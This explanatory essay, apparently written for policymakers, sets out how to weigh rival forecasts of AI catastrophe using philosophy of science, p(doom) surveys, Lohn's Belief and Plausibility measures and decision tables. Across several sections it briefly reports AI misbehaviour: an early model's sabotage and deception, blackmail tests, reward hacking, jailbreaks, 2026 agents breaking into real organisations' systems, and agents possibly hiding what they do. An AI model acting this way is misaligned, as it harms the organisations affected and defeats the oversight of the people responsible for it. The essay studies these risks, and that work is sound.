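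In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and suggested that astronomers had missed a planet. He calculated where it would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that place. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever confirmed its existence, and Einstein's theory of gravitation later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

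Tests of AI need extra assumptions too. Suppose researchers give a model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. A pessimist can say a model that behaves well recognised the test, while an optimist can blame bad behaviour on the researchers' instructions. The optimist has a point about the early version of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that version readily engaged in sabotage and deception when its instructions invited the relevant kind of reasoning. Anthropic says extreme actions were rare and hard to provoke in the final version, though still more common than in earlier models.

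Both excuses are legitimate. Le Verrier used the same kind of excuse twice and was right once. But such an excuse is a new claim, which people can often test. Researchers can rewrite the instructions and repeat the experiment, or check how a model's behaviour changes when it is more confident that the situation is real. Before the test, an official should ask both sides to state which assumptions they accept and what result would then count against their position.

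### Predicting new facts or explaining old ones

Duhem's point seems to let anyone save any theory forever, so the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories over time, which he called a research programme. Its supporters keep a few central assumptions and adjust the others when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain facts that people already know. Neptune was a success for Newton's programme because astronomers found the planet close to where Le Verrier's adjustment predicted it would be.

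Part of Barnett and colleagues' criticism fits Lakatos's terms better. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, or predict that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly. They also say that whenever such evidence arrived, the two replied that their theory had been compatible with it all along. If so, the theory might still rule something out, but its supporters are adjusting it after the fact.

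The defenders can answer that modern AI misbehaves in the ways pessimists expected. A reader commenting on Barnett and colleagues' essay disputes that this was a new prediction. In a 1998 paper, researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. In a 2004 paper, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to go back and forth along one straight stretch. Engineers already knew that a learning system may exploit a badly designed reward, and the reader argues that repeating this does not show special insight.

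This weakens the pessimists' claim to be unusually good forecasters, but not the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody intended. If anything, the old examples support the second claim, because a similar fault has appeared in toy bicycles, Lego robots and commercial chatbots.

An answer elsewhere in the book's supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, shows how an adjustment might become progressive. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to an experiment that seems to favour the optimists by saying that a language model easily swaps personas, so a good persona reveals little about the drives that determine which persona it adopts. This could simply be a way to set aside an unwelcome result. It would be a prediction if they named the conditions in which a model will drop a good persona, which researchers could then test.

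Lakatos set no time limit for giving up a degenerating programme, since a programme can recover. His test can help an official decide whose forecasts to trust, but it cannot show that a scenario is false.

### Whether gradual correction passes the same test

Barnett and colleagues have their own theory, which is that companies will make AI safer the way they made cars, planes and electricity safer, by releasing versions, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. They say that language models became dramatically easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI patched one problem after another.

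Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers get only one try. Developers can test their methods on an AI too weak to defeat humanity, but the methods then have to work the first time on an AI strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line between the two. Their example is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI to pass through many stages of intermediate power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that unfriendly dragons would roast their owners whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether how fast they grow matters.

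Their theory does rule out some things that people could observe in advance. It would count against the theory if old faults kept returning after repeated patches, or if fixes that worked on one generation of models failed on the next. Jailbreaks may be an example of a recurring fault. Users can "jailbreak" a model by finding text that makes it ignore its rules, and in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that no company has managed to prevent this. Barnett and colleagues dismiss jailbreaks when making a different point, arguing that a superintelligence would not necessarily face inputs that people had chosen to provoke it. They may be right, but a fault that survives years of patching is still evidence against how well patching works.

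Barnett and colleagues do not name an observation that would make them give up their theory. They also cannot test its most important claim, that corrections will keep working on an AI that could defeat humanity, so on that point their optimistic theory is no easier to falsify than the pessimists' theory.

S.K. uses *AI 2027* to identify a further assumption. In that scenario, AI advances in stages, but researchers fail to notice that the intermediate system, Agent-3, has acquired the wrong goals because they cannot read its reasoning. The scenario shows that gradual progress is not enough, since developers can only correct faults they can see, though it is not evidence that events will unfold this way. Officials can ask now whether developers are getting better at finding faults. One way to test this is to have one team plant faults in a model and another team look for them.

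### Testing one component: how fast intelligence grows

An AI could become powerful enough to defeat humanity by improving itself faster and faster. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this component separately in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence and asks whether its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeded ours, often put at a factor of hundreds or thousands.

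This requires very fast growth. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Past growth alone cannot confirm a model like this, because a curve can fit decades of data and still be wrong about what comes next. In a 1960 model, continued growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. Population did grow very fast for much of the twentieth century, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad makes the same objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who supports the claim of accelerating growth by comparing Alan Turing's ability to design a computer with an average person's. At best, the comparison is evidence about an early moment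 in computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. One is that so unusual a claim needs unusually strong evidence, and the others are reasons to expect growth to slow:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
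- **One slow part delays the whole.** If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm's work but not the last tenth, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.
- **Physics sets limits.** The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **More computing power buys less and less.** In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

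The last reason depends on how people measure performance. In chess, every 400 rating points a player gains multiplies their expected odds against the same opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and nobody has shown whether ratings or odds are the better measure of intelligence.

Thorstad argues that supporters of the explosive growth claim have not justified it, not that such growth is impossible. How much this helps the official depends on which claim they are checking. The book's argument requires an AI that can defeat humanity, which may take much less than a thousandfold increase, so growth could slow and still pass the dangerous level. Slower growth would do more to weaken the claim that developers get only one try, because they would have more time and more intermediate systems on which to find mistakes.

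### Comparing forecasting records

Forecasters can be judged by published predictions that could fail. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. These predictions are useful because someone who expects superintelligence soon would bet against them.

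*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Debate champions and canvassers are trained humans, as the prediction requires, and donating is an action that costs the donor money. But most people who give to charity do not think they have acted against their own interest, and someone who changes their mind after a debate may not act at all. The study is evidence against the broader claim that AI has little room to surpass trained people at persuasion, but it does not refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. A closer test would be whether AI is better than a skilled fraudster at getting people to hand over their savings.

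A natural comparison for forecasting is the 2026 Metaculus Cup, an online tournament in which AI systems can compete with people. A high place for an AI would count against the prediction only if enough questions were geopolitical and the margin was too large to be luck. Its opponents would also matter, because beating the typical entrant is much easier than beating a trained team with software. Even a clear win would not show that AI can plan or carry out a takeover.

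The *AI 2027* forecasters judged that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later revised this figure upwards. The scenario was somewhat too fast for its first year, but that does not mean change will be slow for decades. The forecasters were also grading their own work, and the speed of progress is almost no evidence of whether a superintelligence would turn against people.

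### What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that, during security tests, AI agents (programs that use computers to carry out tasks on their own) had broken into real organisations' systems without authorisation.

The incidents are evidence against the view that training a model to be helpful is enough to keep it within its instructions. They also make it harder to dismiss the earlier laboratory cases as role-play, because the agents in the incidents affected real organisations.

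The incidents do not show that the agents wanted power or meant to harm people. An agent that breaks into a computer to finish a task or get a better score has done something seriously wrong, but it may have no plans beyond the task. Duhem's problem also applies here, because Anthropic's incidents happened during misconfigured tests, and its agents may have mistaken real computers for part of the exercise.

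Each of the rival theories is consistent with what happened. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to pursue goals that nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues already count reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward in a way its developers did not want, among the most plausible future risks. They can add that the companies noticed the break-ins and could respond. Narayanan and Kapoor can treat the incidents as security failures that ordinary controls should prevent.

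The results of the companies' corrections will be more informative. If gradual correction works, more capable agents should exceed their authority less often, even in situations the corrections did not specifically address. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the fault should keep recurring in new forms. An official could require developers to report how often each new model exceeds its authority on a fixed set of tasks and on some unfamiliar ones. The official would also need independent investigators, because the reported rate could fall just because agents had become better at hiding what they do.

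## Stating the uncertainty with or without a probability

When the official has to decide about the licence, some claims in the superintelligence scenario will still be untested. Experts often sum up their view of the whole scenario as "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, mentions the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. An official who averages the two gets about 50%, which neither man believes. The survey also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research worried least. Learning about the risk may make people worry, or people who already worry may choose to learn about it.

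### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of this risk, though they do not object to forecasting as research. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, and that nobody has any of these for extinction from AI.

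To estimate a probability from past cases, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of similar events with a known frequency. Choosing the set always involves some intuition, but when insurers estimate the risk of a car accident, a different choice might change the result by only about 20%. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

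A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they know how quickly impacts become rarer as asteroids get bigger, and they can extend this pattern to sizes that nobody has seen hit the Earth. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on what governments do about them, and nobody has a reliable theory of either.

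Even a lot of data doesn't help much without such a theory. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a curve that researchers fitted to the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to the whole human population. This gives a probability of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack will wipe out humanity within fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The death tolls in the data span a factor of about a thousand, and the estimate assumes that the curve holds over a further factor of ten million. If the curve bends slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower. Terrorists, unlike asteroids, can also change their methods.

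Another approach is to divide the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump had to survive six stages and Silver gave him a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination, and Silver's likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent, when whatever carried a candidate through one stage would help him in the next. The steps towards an AI disaster may be connected too. For example, a company that skips one safety test is probably more likely to skip the next.

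Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only a subjective probability, a number that expresses the forecaster's confidence rather than a measured frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor call these numbers feelings in disguise. They add that a government owes the public an explanation when it restricts what people may do, and that a forecaster with only a feeling can't supply one.

### What forecasters said in 2022 and since

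The most elaborate attempt to collect such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made their own forecasts, then joined online groups of either specialists or superforecasters. They debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them. The specialists and superforecasters also tried to persuade each other. Because nobody could be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, FRI tried paying people for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants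 would say.

Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), months of argument barely changed any participant's mind. The researchers say this would be puzzling if the participants had been methodically weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will be able to embarrass them by showing they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

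Part of the gap may come from who took part. Readers commenting under FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement.

In 2025, FRI scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who used the estimates to prefer the superforecasters'. The scores weaken that advice where a forecast depends on how fast AI improves, but accuracy in predicting a model's exam results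 doesn't establish accuracy in predicting extinction.

A newer survey, conducted in May and June 2026 and reported in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), counts it as a catastrophe if more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave a 2% probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Asking about each case separately helps the official distinguish disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it would then be. The survey also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% probability and the median expert 62%, so superforecasters don't always expect less harm from AI than experts do.

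An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make them. In March 2026, the mean estimate there was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

The way a survey asks for a probability can greatly change the answer. titotal quotes a test in which FRI asked college graduates for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. FRI then gave people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer was then 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. People who think about risk professionally are probably harder to sway, as an FRI employee suggests under the tournament announcement, but the test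 did not include them.

### Whether anyone can score the forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor use an example to argue against setting these problems aside and trusting whoever has the best record. Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G says 1% even when the true probability is one in a million. F is clearly better, and the question is how many forecasts we would need to see before we could tell.

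The answer depends on how we award points. The Brier score takes the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If we write ε for G's minimum of 0.01 and ignore constant factors, the calculation goes like this:

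1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of all events.
2. On those events, F's average advantage is about ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score.
3. Over all events, the advantage shrinks to about ε² and ε³, or one ten-thousandth and one millionth.
4. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N).
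5. F's advantage shows up only when this standard deviation is smaller than the advantage. N therefore has to be around 1/ε⁴, a hundred million, under the logarithmic score, and around 1/ε⁶, a trillion, under the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events. But in their example F and G predict different events, and luck in which events each of them got is most of what hides F's advantage. If both predicted the same events, their scores would differ only on the rare ones, and a similar calculation shows that about 100,000 forecasts would be enough to detect the difference under either scoring rule.

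We could also ask the forecasters only about rare events. If a thousand events have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about five should happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. The actual count would be fairly good evidence about which forecaster to trust.

This still doesn't give the official a reliable estimate of extinction from AI. A forecaster might have a good record on a thousand rare floods and factory explosions, but we would have to assume that the same skill applies to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record of predicting elections is no reason to believe a forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. This objection is stronger than the one about huge numbers of forecasts, because collecting more forecasts can't remove it.

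They also think scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of their range. But a high answer can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should say about 1%, because that is the average.

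### Replies to the unreliability argument

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers still judge probabilities but express them less clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and one reader may take "negligible" to mean 1% and another one in a million. Numbers also let people follow how opinion changes as evidence arrives. In mid-December 2021 the Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34%. It reached 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February.

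The example shows that a number can help with an unusual event. However, Russia had invaded its neighbours before, and everyone could check the forecast within about a year. Giving a number also doesn't always make a person's view clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for someone with an estimate about a thousand times lower.

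A different reply accepts that nobody knows the probability but denies that this justifies treating it as close to zero. Someone unsure how to estimate the risk should give some weight to each of several methods, such as relying on humanity's long survival, trusting AI experts or judging the arguments directly. If they give 10% weight to a view that puts the risk at 10%, their overall estimate must be at least 1%. To reach an estimate of one in a million, they would have to be almost certain that every pessimistic view is wrong, which fits poorly with claiming not to know the probability.

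titotal calls a mistake that this reasoning can encourage "humility bias". A man named Ed knows nothing about volcanoes, and someone asks him how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Ed's mistake was to ignore his knowledge that eruptions like this almost never happen. We can't correct an estimate for superintelligence that way, because the absence of past disasters is little evidence about a technology that nobody has had before. But titotal's warning still applies to how people choose their weights. If a person gives a 1% chance to every disaster they can't rule out, a hundred unrelated invented disasters are enough to make the end of the world more likely than not. The weight a gloomy view deserves depends on the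 evidence for the steps it describes, so an official who hasn't examined those steps can't justify the weight by appealing to humility.

The unreliability of risk estimates also counts against confident claims that restrictions would do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and says a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, but that principle is about who has to justify a policy and doesn't make their own prediction more reliable.

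A second reader objects that even if everyone agreed on a probability, a government judging a policy would still need to know how much the policy would change it. We can calculate the risk from asteroids on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect them, and then estimate how much a deflection programme would reduce it. With AI, it is hard to say what "doing nothing about the risk" would mean, because companies already work on making their products controllable in order to sell them. An official who hears "5%" doesn't know whether the expert has assumed that governments will require something like the licence.

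### Belief and Plausibility

A single number also doesn't show how much the expert knows. People can say 50% because they have tossed a coin ten thousand times or because they have no idea. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking for two more numbers so that the official can tell these cases apart.

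Lohn uses a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You could say three different things about the chance of rolling a star:

- One side in six certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this **Belief**.
- Two sides are certainly blank, and any of the other four might have a star. The **Plausibility** of a star, which is what remains after you remove the evidence against it, is therefore 4/6.
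- A third of the sides you have seen have a star, so if the unseen sides are like the seen ones, the **probability** is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance, and it closes when you see the other three sides.

Belief in an outcome and Belief in its opposite don't have to add up to 1. If a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses a man of murder, you have 80% Belief that he is guilty. But you don't have 20% Belief that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still happen to accuse the right man.

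Lohn represents an expert's view of a catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: C for the evidence that it will happen, N for the evidence that it won't, and I for ignorance. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. For the die, [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

He applies this to a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.25 and a "sceptical" group put it at 0.001. (FRI, which ran the study with 22 participants, gives 20% and 0.12% in its own summary.) The two groups in Lohn's version are 250 times apart, yet they could agree completely about the evidence in favour of a catastrophe:

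| Group | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

On these numbers, the sceptics think they have strong evidence that there will be no catastrophe, while the concerned group think almost nobody knows anything about whether there will be one. An official who learned this could stop asking for more disaster scenarios and examine the sceptics' evidence.

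Lohn doesn't claim that the groups really thought this. Nobody asked them the questions that would have settled whether their Beliefs differed, but he infers that they probably did, because the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

### Testing Lohn's method

The 250-fold gap in this example depends on the formula for probability. Someone who instead assumed that each unseen side of the die is equally likely to have a star or be blank would give a star a probability of 5/12 instead of 1/3. If we likewise count half of each group's ignorance towards catastrophe, the sceptics' probability becomes about 0.25 and the concerned group's about 0.5, which is only a factor of two apart on the same evidence. This supports Lohn's claim that a single probability hides a lot,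 but it also means the official can't convert an expert's probability into Belief and Plausibility without knowing how the expert handled their ignorance.

Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. The analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined Belief rises to 0.32.

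If the probability that each expert doesn't assign to a catastrophe counts as confidence that none will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.03 for agreement that a catastrophe will happen, 0.68 for agreement that it won't, and 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the other two numbers so they add up to 1. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn also considers an analyst who gives each expert's view only 30% weight and assigns the other 70% to ignorance.

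| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Confidence in no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Confidence in no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Same, with experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Same, with experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Same, with experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

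The same two experts can therefore give the official a Belief anywhere between 3% and 32%. Most of this difference comes from what the experts mean by the remainder, which the official can find out by asking them.

Choosing a rule is harder. Dempster's and Yager's rules assume that each expert brings separate evidence, so two experts' weak reasons to expect a catastrophe can combine into a stronger one. If both experts formed their views by reading the same articles, these rules count the articles twice. Logarithmic pooling, the last rule in the table, suits that case better because it produces a compromise between the experts' views. Experts on AI risk read many of the same papers, so the official should be wary of any combined number higher than every expert's own.

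Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. One mechanic is 99% sure that your car won't start because of the battery, and another is 99% sure that it's the starter motor. Each leaves a 1% chance that it's the fuel pump. Because the fuel pump is the only cause both consider possible, the rule discards everything else and assigns the fuel pump 100%.

Lohn admits that the rules can conflict and lead to paradoxes, and that the inputs are still judgements about something nobody can measure. He adds that analysts have had more practice with probabilities, so their estimates of Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate. His main aim is to help people explain what they disagree about.

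A high Plausibility is also easy to misuse. Lohn expects that because so little is known about AI, the numbers may be alarmingly large and lead governments to act more aggressively. But any outcome that nobody has studied, even an invented disaster, has a Plausibility close to 1 because there is no evidence against it. If an expert reports a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, the official has a good reason to pay for research, which could narrow the gap, but so far has little evidence that the licence is needed.

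### Outcomes that are missing from the list

A probability, a Belief and a Plausibility all need a named outcome, and some of the worst results of AI may be ones nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation" to address this problem. They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Writing new scenarios moves events out of the last group before they happen. Without new scenarios, analysts easily assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

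An agency writes the stories and insurance underwriters estimate the risk. The underwriters revise their estimates in response to real events, and the agency publishes each story with an updated estimate before writing the next.

A detailed scenario is more useful to underwriters and officials than a general claim such as "AI helps terrorists". In one of the paper's stories, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes five vials in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars on a winter morning, when nobody notices his gloves and mask. Five thousand people ride in those cars before the authorities close the system. An underwriter can ask how many people could get into such a laboratory, and an official can ask which step would have been easiest to stop.

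The paper recommends keeping the writers independent of the underwriters. This makes sense because a writer who spends weeks inventing a disaster is likely to find it more believable than a stranger would. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. The paper expects the procedure to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because underwriters can give a low probability to a story with implausible steps.

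Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to dark speculation, since an underwriter who estimates the probability of a new kind of attack lacks a reference class too. The method helps more with listing outcomes than with quantifying them. The official should treat the total for all the stories as incomplete, because it leaves out the ones that nobody has written. The method suits the nerve agent scenario well, because underwriters know how to estimate medical costs and property damage, and the paper's mathematical model assumes that the average loss is finite. It suits human extinction less well, because nobody would be left to make a claim and people disagree about whether any finite sum could represent the loss.

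### What to ask an expert

An official who hears that "the risk from AI is 5%" can ask the expert:

- **What exactly would have to happen, and by when?** The answer may be human extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity or a permanent loss of control, and these can have very different probabilities.
- **What have you assumed about AI progress and about what governments will do?** If the expert has assumed that something like the licence will exist, the number can't show whether the licence is needed.
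- **How strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?** These are Lohn's two extra questions. If both answers are "weak", the 5% mostly expresses ignorance.
- **Where does the number come from?** A frequency, a model and a hunch deserve different amounts of trust. If it is a model with several steps, the official should ask whether the steps are connected.
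- **Would you also say "1 in 20"?** If the expert hesitates, the wording may have produced the number.
- **Whose work did you rely on?** Five experts who read the same three papers are not five separate pieces of evidence.
- **What could we observe in the next two years that would double your estimate or cut it in half?** The official can then check whether the expert really changes their mind.
- **How much would the licence change the number, and which step would it interrupt?** An expert who can't answer may still be right about the danger, but has not yet given the official a reason to choose the licence over another measure.

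## Finding measures that rival forecasts share

Even after asking the experts better questions, the official may not have a probability that both camps accept. The official may not need one to judge a measure that both camps' forecasts support, and a simple table of scores can show when that is the case.

### When no probability is needed

Suppose the government can either do nothing or require AI developers to admit independent auditors and report serious incidents. The official scores the two options in arbitrary units, with 0 for an ordinary future without the new rules. In the extreme future, a superintelligence escapes human control.

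| Option | Ordinary future | Extreme future |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | −1000 |
| Audits and incident reporting | +2 | −800 |

In the ordinary future, auditors find enough faults in AI products to be worth slightly more than they cost. In the extreme future, they sometimes discover the danger early enough to reduce the damage. Decision theorists say that audits "dominate" inaction because they do better in both futures. Someone who is sure of either future will therefore choose audits, and so will someone who is undecided, whatever probabilities they give the two.

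The official doesn't need to know how well audits would work against a superintelligence, because audits would still be preferable even if they improved the extreme score only from −1000 to −999.

Now suppose audits cost slightly more than they are worth in the ordinary future, so they score −2 there. If p is the probability of the extreme future, the expected score is −2(1 − p) − 800p for audits and −1000p for doing nothing. Audits do better when 202p is greater than 2, which means p is above about 1%. If the extreme future is extinction, these scores favor audits at the 3% probability given by the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, but not at the 0.38% given by the median superforecaster.

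Whether audits are a shared measure therefore depends on a few units in the ordinary column. This helps the official, because the ordinary future is the one people can study. They can compare the total cost of auditors' fees and delays with the value of the faults auditors find.

The extreme column also needs checking. A clean audit report might give a company false confidence and make a disaster worse, so that audits scored −1100 in that column. With +2 in the ordinary column, audits would then be the better choice only if p were below about 2%, and the people most afraid of superintelligence would have the strongest reason to oppose them.

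The table also assumes that the choice of policy doesn't change how likely each future is. Suppose a clean report encouraged a company to build a model it wouldn't otherwise have built, and this raised the probability of the extreme future from 1% to 2%. The expected score would be −10 without audits and about −14 with them, even though audits are better in both columns. Before relying on dominance, an official should find out whether auditors miss serious faults and what companies do after a clean report.

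Policy writers often call measures "no-regret" or "low-regret". The regret of a measure in a given future is how far it falls short of the best option in that future. If audits score +2 in the ordinary future and −800 in the extreme one, they have no regret in either. If they instead score −2 in the ordinary future, their regret there is 2, whereas doing nothing has a regret of 200 in the extreme future. Whether the government should accept the small regret to avoid the large one depends on how likely each future is.

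### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) describes how people who disagree about basic principles still make laws together. One person wants to protect endangered species because she thinks people have duties to nature. Another thinks the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third hopes that some obscure plant will provide a medicine. All three can support the same law. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement" because the parties agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, but not on the deeper theory.

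The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission reached such an agreement when they wrote guidelines for judges. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence about how small changes in a sentence affect the number of crimes. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had been giving.

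Sunstein thinks agreements like this make losing easier to accept, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". For example, someone who loses a vote on AI audits doesn't have to concede that a superintelligence is coming.

He also warns that agreement doesn't make a result good. The commission may have copied the prejudices of earlier judges into its guidelines. Similarly, support for audits from two camps with opposite forecasts shows that audits are politically possible, but someone still has to check that auditors can find dangerous faults.

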